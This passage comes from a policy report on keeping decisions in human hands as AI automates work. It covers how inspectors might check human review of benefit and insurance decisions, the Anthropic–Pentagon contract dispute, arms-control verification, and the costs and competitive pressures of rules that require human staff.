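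By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), lawyers for both sides proposed a schedule that would give them until March 2027 to argue whether the case can cover a whole class of patients. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the lawsuit began.

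### Voiding decisions and punishing signers

The most direct sanction is to void any decision that a person did not really make. In April 2021 an Amsterdam court nullified Uber's automated dismissal of several drivers and ordered their reinstatement, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Voiding decisions removes the benefit of breaking the rule, and the people affected have a reason to go to court.

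However, an organisation can reissue the same decision with better documentation of the human sign-off, or settle with the few who sue. People who are wrongly approved have no reason to sue. Courts also can't undo an air strike, and they may hesitate to void 300,000 decisions at once.

Making the signer personally liable gives her a reason to read the file. US law has done this for company accounts since 2002, and a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison. But an employer can hire someone willing to sign, insure her and give her more files than anyone could read. Green's work on oversight suggests that she would then take the blame for faulty software. She might also refuse every doubtful application to protect herself. Making the manager who set her workload liable too would be fairer and probably more effective.

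### Counting minutes and staff

A minimum review time would have ruled out the reported 1.2-second denials. But reviewers can easily fake compliance by opening a file, waiting ten minutes and clicking "approve". Honest reviewers would waste time on simple cases, and managers might treat the minimum as the most time any case should get.

Staffing ratios are harder to fake, since payroll records put an upper limit on the time reviewers could have spent. The benefits agency with ten reviewers and 12,000 cases a day cannot have spent more than 24 seconds on each case on average, even if its logs record longer reviews. But a ratio can only prove that proper review was impossible, not that it took place. An agency can meet a required ratio by hiring unqualified people, counting managers as reviewers, or reclassifying most cases as ones that software may clear alone.

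Logs can show which documents a reviewer opened, for how long, and whether she recorded her own view before seeing the recommendation. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. But a reviewer can scroll through documents without reading them, or have another AI system write the view she records as her own. The organisation also controls logs that might incriminate it, so an outside body should hold a copy. Very detailed logs would also subject reviewers to the kind of machine supervision that the EESC objected to in 2018.

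### Override rates and planted errors

A low override rate may mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers are passive. Suppose reviewers at two agencies each overturn 2% of the software's recommendations, and never overturn a correct one. At the first agency, the software is wrong in 2.5% of cases and reviewers catch four-fifths of the errors, so 0.5% of decisions remain wrong. At the second, the software is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch a fifth of the errors, so 8% remain wrong. An inspector who saw only the override rates could not tell the two agencies apart. If she set a target override rate, reviewers could meet it by overturning recommendations in a few trivial cases.

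Unannounced test cases would reveal the difference. If an inspector slipped 20 fake files with known errors into each agency's queue, reviewers would catch about 16 at the first and four at the second. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. In undercover tests reported in 2015, US airport screeners missed banned items in 67 of 70 attempts, although each checkpoint was fully staffed and screeners looked at every bag.

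Organisations can learn to recognise when they are being tested. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A benefits office could similarly spot fictitious claimants by their lack of earlier records and send their files to its most careful caseworker. Inspectors would have to give these claimants convincing histories and change them often. They also can't test every decision-maker this way, since they couldn't plant a fictitious budget or war among a minister's papers.

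### Measuring human influence

An audit of human influence would answer the question that the SCHUFA test leaves open. Suppose an auditor gives each of 100 borderline files to two caseworkers, telling one that the software recommends approval and the other that it recommends refusal. If the caseworkers approve 90 files when told the software recommends approval and 15 when told it recommends refusal, the recommendation largely determines the result. If they judge the files for themselves, the two numbers should be about the same.

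RAND's planned agency audits have a wider aim, but there is no agreed standard for how much influence the software's advice may have. Following advice is sensible if it is usually right, and testing people on borderline files overstates how often they follow it. An agency could also choose easy files for the audit or warn its staff. The experiment can't detect agenda control either, because both caseworkers see the same options and neither sees the ones the software left out.

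Several of these checks together are much harder to game than any one alone. Payroll records and planted errors are probably the best pair, since neither relies on the organisation's own account of what its reviewers did. The presumption that software made the decision would then give the organisation a reason to cooperate.

### When the state itself delegates

All of these checks need an inspector who is independent of the organisation, which is harder to arrange when the government has handed over the work. The SCHUFA case was formally a claim against the German state of Hesse, because the state's data protection regulator had declined to act on the applicant's complaint. Article 22 also lets national law authorise automated decisions if it provides safeguards, so a government with a majority can often legalise its own delegation.

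Courts need someone with a right to sue before they can act. Albania's opposition deputies could not get the Constitutional Court to review the provisions on Diella. The US Supreme Court accepted an agency's formal approval of a private company's figures without asking how carefully the agency had checked them. National auditors and parliamentary committees can investigate without a plaintiff, but they generally depend on the government for access and can only embarrass it. Secret military programmes may have no outside inspector at all.

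### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits. The AI company Anthropic always barred the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War, from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have known if officials had broken the terms.

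In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

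Thayer (2026), a supporter of the Pentagon's position, reasonably argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. It is also odd for a private company to guard public authority, since voters cannot remove its executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said that some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely and reliably.

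The courts have disagreed about the designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

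Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

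Neither ruling settles whether a machine may decide to kill. Even Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so a complete victory for Anthropic would protect the company but wouldn't guarantee the limit. If five companies could supply a suitable model, and each independently had an 80% chance of insisting on the limit, the chance that all five would insist is 33% (0.8⁵), and the Pentagon needs just one to give way. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, although Congress would still need inspectors with security clearance to check compliance.

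### Can one country check another?

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and satellites can photograph missile silos. But satellite photographs cannot show whether a launch requires an officer's approval, and a software update could remove that requirement without changing the missile itself.

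The uncertainty can last for decades. A Soviet system from the 1980s known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, was meant to allow retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, and accounts still differ on how much of it was automatic.

Governments are unlikely to let a rival inspect their launch software, because the rival might learn how to disable it. They could instead require a physical step, such as two officers turning keys in a circuit that no computer can close, and let foreign observers watch an exercise. The exercise would show that people must act to launch, but not whether an AI system had supplied the warning and the options. The Lima statement doesn't provide for even this limited check, and any promise of human control in the Manchester Compact would be equally hard to check.

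Without inspections, the main safeguard is nuclear powers' fear of an accidental launch. That fear is a weaker restraint on drones and missile defence, where the side that removes its human operators may gain several seconds.

### Which functions are easiest to police?

| Function | What an inspector can check | What is likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a power grid | Whether crews can do it in an unannounced drill | Whether they would notice subtly bad advice |
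| Refusing benefits or insurance claims | Signers, workloads and responses to planted errors | Why a reviewer agreed in a particular case |
| Giving judgment in court | The hearing, the written reasons and any appeal | How much of the evidence the judge studied |
| Choosing military targets | Logs and intelligence files, with security clearance | Nearly everything, from the public |
| Launching another country's nuclear weapons | Physical controls, if that country agrees | The launch software and the advice leaders receive |
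| Setting prices or drafting policy options | Formal approvals | The alternatives that software left out |

Human control of a power grid is probably the easiest to enforce, because crews have to show that they can restart a simulated network, which they can't do just by signing a form. Human control over refusals of benefits and insurance comes next, since there are enough refusals for planted errors and payroll checks to work.

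Drafting policy options is among the hardest reserved functions to enforce, even in a government that allows inspections, because an inspector would need to know which alternatives a competent team would have found without the software. For a few major decisions a year, a parliament could pay such a team to draw up its own list and compare it with the one that reached the minister. Nobody could do that for the thousands of small price changes that a supermarket's software makes every day.

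## What would reserving functions cost, and who would pay?

Reserving a function for people could cost almost nothing or put a company out of business, depending on how often people must act and whether a rival can do the same work without them. A board that sets an AI system's goals once a year loses little time, while a bank that waits for a person to approve each trade would lose most of its trading to faster banks. The published estimates come mainly from transport and the EU's AI Act, and they leave out much of the cost.

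### Wages, delay, errors and lost business

The benefits agency described earlier would need 250 reviewers if each of its 12,000 daily cases took ten minutes to review. At €40 an hour, they would cost €20 million a year, or €6.67 a case. Taxpayers would pay, although the treasury would get some of the money back in income tax and social contributions.

Claimants would wait longer. If human review added two days to every claim, it would keep 24,000 households waiting at any one time.

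Claimants would also get worse decisions if the software is more accurate than the staff. Suppose caseworkers get 5% of cases wrong and the software gets 1% wrong. Leaving the decisions to caseworkers then causes 480 extra errors a day, or 120,000 in a year of 250 working days. Some of these errors favour the claimant, but many hurt the people the reservation is supposed to protect.

The agency can't lose business to a rival, because nobody else pays the benefits. But if an insurer keeps people in its claims department and its competitors don't, customers may leave for cheaper or faster cover, and the insurer's shareholders and staff bear the loss.

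Governments have some control over these costs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent burdens, so part of the cost gap results from policy. They also propose taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. But they expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which would make human participation more expensive later.

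### A 100-hour process

Suppose a company takes 100 hours to approve a new supplier. It keeps ten of those hours for people and has AI do the rest 100 times faster, in 0.9 hours. The process now takes 10.9 hours, about a ninth of the original time, but a rival that automates everything needs only one hour.

Faster AI widens the gap. If AI works 1,000 times faster than people, the company takes 10.09 hours and its rival takes six minutes. The part of a process that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Hiring more people would let the company handle more suppliers at once, but each approval would still take more than ten hours.

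Having people set goals once a year slows a company far less than involving them in every approval. Suppose people spend 100 hours a year deciding what the company wants from its suppliers, including how much extra it will pay to avoid child labour, and leave the individual approvals to AI. The fully automated rival, working round the clock on one approval at a time, completes 8,760 a year. A company with ten human hours in each approval completes about 804. A company that stops all work for its 100-hour discussion completes 8,660, or 1.1% fewer than the rival. It could also keep working during the discussion by having the AI follow last year's goals.

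This cheaper arrangement gives the company less control. If the goals contain a mistake, the AI may approve thousands of suppliers before anyone discusses the goals again.

### Two people on every train

US railways have had to put at least two crew members on most trains since June 2024. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The agency described the benefits but lacked the data to put a dollar value on them.

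The figure is so low because it includes no wages for second crew members. Two-thirds of it pays for alerters on trains that the rule allows to run with one person. These devices stop a train when the driver no longer responds. The rest is for operating rules, notices, risk assessments, reports and government administration.

The railways argued in court that the rule's largest cost was the savings they would have to give up. In *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit rejected this as speculation by two votes to one, because a railway may still use one-person crews if it shows that they are as safe as two-person crews. The majority added that the agency's cost estimate for a stricter proposal in 2016 had included only $2.01 million over ten years for employing second crew members.

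Labour agreements help explain why the measured cost was so small. According to Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule*, these agreements already kept all the largest railways from using one-person crews when the rule came out, so at first it required little change from them. If the agreements ended and one person could run a train safely, a railway with 5,000 conductors who cost $100,000 each would forgo savings of $500 million a year, more than 500 times the official annual figure. A reservation usually costs least when it begins, before there is a good machine to replace the people.

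The exception for operations that are "as safe or safer" is meant to deal with this, though the railways called that standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". Such an exception makes sense when people reserve a function for safety, but not when they reserve it because they want to govern themselves.

The evidence that a second person makes trains safer is also thin. In 2019 the agency said its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* still criticizes the rule for this lack of evidence, and the group's foundation supported the railways in court. The agency relied partly on research and partly on accounts from railway workers, including one about a conductor who ran onto the nose of an engine to warn a child on the track. It had begun work on the issue after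 a train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013 and killed 47 people. The judges thought this was enough for a precautionary rule, citing an earlier opinion that an agency need not wait for a disaster before acting to prevent it.

### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly a large airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had Dutch and German aerospace centres assess the idea, with EU research money. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) found that most categories of airline cost would not change. Airlines would have to pay for extra training and for systems that detect a sick pilot, keep the aircraft safe and help the returning pilot catch up. The researchers expected no economic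 gain unless regulators let crews work longer hours, and found no sign that regulators planned to.

They also found that the second pilot does useful work that is easily overlooked. In one simulated flight, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot returned. An earlier simulation suggested that a colleague notices an incapacitated pilot after about 90 seconds, and the available sensors were less reliable than a person. A pilot who has just woken up may need up to 35 minutes to recover fully.

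EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). But the project compared two pilots with one pilot assisted by mostly existing automation, and manufacturers had not shared details of all their planned systems, so its results don't show how safe an airliner would be with much better AI.

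Exceptions to a staffing rule also cost money, because somebody has to check that operators meet the conditions. In September 2026 the US aviation regulator withdrew its authorisation for flying Cessna Citation jets with one pilot, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the earlier rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

### Estimates for the AI Act

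The cost estimates for the EU's AI Act cover the supervision and documentation of AI systems. The European Commission paid the think tank CEPS and two consultancies to produce the main study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics*, whose numbers appear to come from that study, puts compliance at about €29,277 a year for one AI model, including €7,764 for human oversight. At €40 an hour, €7,764 pays for about 47 minutes of work per working day, or about a quarter of a second for each of the benefits agency's 12,000 daily cases.

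Critics of the Act published much higher figures. The Center for Data Innovation estimated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years, and said a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. The Center is part of ITIF, a US think tank whose donors include technology companies. CEPS (2021) replied that a new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, but that a company that already had one would not pay the full amount.

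According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left these systems out of the official assessment because most companies making AI already had them. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, cites a German AI Association figure of €300,000 a year in operating costs. That is nearly 40 times the oversight figure, but the two figures cover different costs, and neither is an estimate of the cost of reserving a whole task for people.

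### The competition game

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight may fall too far behind to compete. A game with two insurers shows when this would happen. Each earns €10 million a year and can either reserve claims decisions for people or automate them. Automating saves an insurer €1 million and takes €5 million of business from a rival that has not automated. But each insurer that automates also creates risks, such as a faulty system damaging trust in insurance, and these cost each of the two insurers €2 million.

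| Profit in € millions (A, B) | B reserves | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A reserves | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| A automates | 14, 3 | 7, 7 |

Insurers A and B each earn €4 million more by automating, whatever the other does. So both automate and earn €7 million each, although they would have earned €10 million each if both had reserved the work for humans. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither insurer is reckless or short-sighted.

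The result depends on the numbers, however. If automating saved €5 million instead of €1 million, both insurers would earn €11 million by automating, and a rule against it would make them poorer. If customers didn't switch insurers, keeping the work for people would be the better choice even without a law, because an insurer that automated alone would save €1 million, lose €2 million to the new risks and end up with €9 million.

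Competitors that face each other year after year can sometimes cooperate without a public rule. An insurer that breaks an understanding not to automate gains €4 million in the first year but loses €3 million in every later year, once its rival has automated too. Breaking it is therefore not worthwhile unless the insurer gives little weight to later losses or can drive its rival out of business first. But an agreement not to automate might break competition law, so insurers would probably need a public rule.

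### Changing the payoffs

A government can change the insurers' incentives by charging those that automate claims decisions for access to its market. If the charge is more than €4 million a year, both insurers do better by reserving those decisions for humans. If inspectors catch only 40% of violations, the charge has to exceed €10 million per violation caught. Smith, Dong and Yang (2025) study penalties of this kind in *Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information*. Such penalties give self-interested players a reason to choose what a planner would want, even when the planner can't monitor them perfectly.

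Access rules work best when they cover every competitor. California's rule on refusals of medical care applies to all the health plans the state regulates, so none of them loses customers to another that lets software refuse care. The train crew rule applies to railways but not to lorries. In 2022 the railways' trade association submitted a study warning that automation could give road haulage an advantage in labour costs. The association has an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. If freight moved to driverless lorries, the rule would protect fewer jobs on trains.

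Foreign competition is harder to deal with. A country can require human decisions from any company that sells insurance to its residents, including foreign ones, but it can't impose that rule on the companies its exporters compete with abroad. Customers there may buy from whoever is cheapest. For export industries, the country needs an agreement with other countries, which will work only as well as they can check one another's compliance.

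Shared danger can also make cooperation easier. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to build AI that matches people at most tasks, and finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. In the insurance game, an insurer can gain at most €6 million by automating, so automating stops being worthwhile once the insurer would do itself more harm than that. But a company that thinks its own system is safe will still automate.

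### Are the rivals' gains real?

The competition argument depends on the assumption that automating makes a player more effective. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) offer a counterexample in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper that models a power grid. Some players in the model generate electricity, and others buy it for groups of consumers. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, but all lose if supply and demand don't match. The researchers gave AI to between one and twelve players of each type and ran each version 50 times, for 1,000 rounds.

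They tested four possible advantages of AI separately. AI could let a player act more often, lose contact with the network less often, pick the best option more reliably, or consider every possible option instead of only those close to its current choice. Only the last caused problems. As more players gained it, more of the simulations drifted into a stable but much worse state. Players in the model occasionally choose badly by chance. A player limited to small steps makes small mistakes, which others can correct, but one that can choose any option can unbalance the grid so badly that the others can't make up for it.

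Limits on AI also had a downside. The grid's shortfall from the best possible result was about 20% of the bad state's shortfall when all the players could take only small steps, and about 0.3% when just a few AI players could choose freely. In this model, a grid with a few unrestricted AI players did better than one with none, and both did better than the bad state that too many could cause.

RAND paid for the work from donations and its research division's income. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and their own model does not include failures that spread from one power line to the next. They recommend human oversight or limiting AI to less critical positions. However, their simulations tested limits on how far a player could move at once, and engineers could build such a limit into software without requiring human approval.

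### The case that people decide worse

The strongest argument against reserving functions is that human decisions are often slow and arbitrary, and other people suffer as a result. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had an 88% chance of success with one immigration judge and 5% with another in the same building. Reserving asylum decisions for people would preserve that disparity, whereas a single piece of software would at least treat two identical applications alike.

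People can also be less accurate than algorithms. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York judges' pretrial release decisions with an algorithm's predictions. It estimated that the algorithm could have reduced missed court appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without increasing missed appearances. This was a simulation, and judges may care about things that the algorithm ignored. But if the estimate is even roughly right, many defendants were jailed because judges made the decisions instead of the algorithm.

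Delay causes harm even when the final decision is correct. A family that waits six weeks for food aid goes without it in the meantime. Officials who keep a human decision-maker for the sake of dignity or accountability rarely meet the people who wait longer as a result. Those people are often poor, and nobody asks them whether the extra human attention is worth the longer wait.

### What the replies can support

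Defenders of reserved functions can answer that average error rates hide the worst failures. Caseworkers make different mistakes on different days, while a fault in shared software can affect everyone at once. Suppose the software is normally wrong in 1% of cases, but a hidden fault raises this to 30% for a whole year. Caseworkers who are wrong in 5% of cases make fewer errors over the long run only if such faults occur more often than about once every seven years. If staff find and repair the fault after a month, the software's error rate for that year is 3.4%, still lower than the caseworkers'. The risk of such faults is therefore a good reason to reserve the power to suspend the software, but a weaker reason to have people decide every case.

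Another reply is that reserving functions for people protects public trust. People who lose a court case may accept the result more readily if a judge has heard them, and a government that loses its citizens' trust may find taxes and laws harder to enforce. More than 98.5% of the roughly 13,500 comments on the train crew rule supported it, but commenters are not a random sample, and unions had a strong interest in the rule. Trust can also change. People might come to prefer getting an answer from software in a minute to waiting a month for an official, and that preference might be justified.

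The best reply to the objection about cost is that the ability to reverse a decision to automate is easier to keep than to rebuild. Suppose it costs an agency €2 million a year to keep enough trained people and €100 million to rebuild the capability from nothing. Keeping them is worthwhile if the chance of needing them in any year is above 2%. Rebuilding would also take time, during which the agency would have neither trustworthy software nor people who could do the work.

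However, keeping this option requires people to do only some of the work. In the earlier example, caseworkers who decided every case would make 120,000 more errors a year than the software. The agency could avoid most of those errors by having caseworkers decide only a small share of the cases, enough to stay in practice.

### Which functions face the most competition?

This table lists the functions from least to most exposed to competition. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured exposure on a common scale.

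| Function | Who could gain by automating first | What people could reserve at low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Almost nobody, since countries don't compete to count votes faster | Voting and certifying the result |
| Courts | Foreign courts and private arbitrators, mainly in business disputes | Judgments in criminal and family cases |
| Power grids | Few direct rivals, although high prices hurt industries that export | Choosing whom to cut off, restarting the network and suspending the AI |
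| Nuclear command | Rival states, if they believe that minutes matter | The decision to launch |
| Corporate management | Any company in the same market | Goals, mergers and large closures |
| Finance | Banks and traders almost anywhere | Lending policy, loss limits and the power to halt trading |

Nuclear command is the hardest function to classify. The rivalry is intense, but a state with missiles on submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so it gains little by launching a few minutes sooner. An accidental launch could also lead to that state's own destruction, so in the terms of the insurance game, the harm to itself outweighs anything it could gain. This reasoning applies much less to early warning and planning, where both sides want to be faster.

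Reserving elections and courts for humans puts a country at little disadvantage against its rivals, but tight budgets can still be a reason to automate them. A finance ministry facing a court backlog, for example, may want to automate judgments even without pressure from other countries.

In corporate management, the competitive disadvantage of reserving decisions for people depends mostly on how often they must decide. Directors who take several weeks to approve a merger lose little to a rival whose software could approve it in an hour, because regulators and shareholders also need time. A supermarket chain whose manager must approve every price change would be slower than its competitors every day.

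Finance is the most exposed to these costs because orders take a fraction of a second and money crosses borders easily. If one country required a person to approve each trade, most of the trading would probably move to another, along with the jobs and tax revenue. A bank's directors could instead decide how much its trading software may lose in a day, with staff ready to stop the software. Exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, which gives people time to decide what to do.
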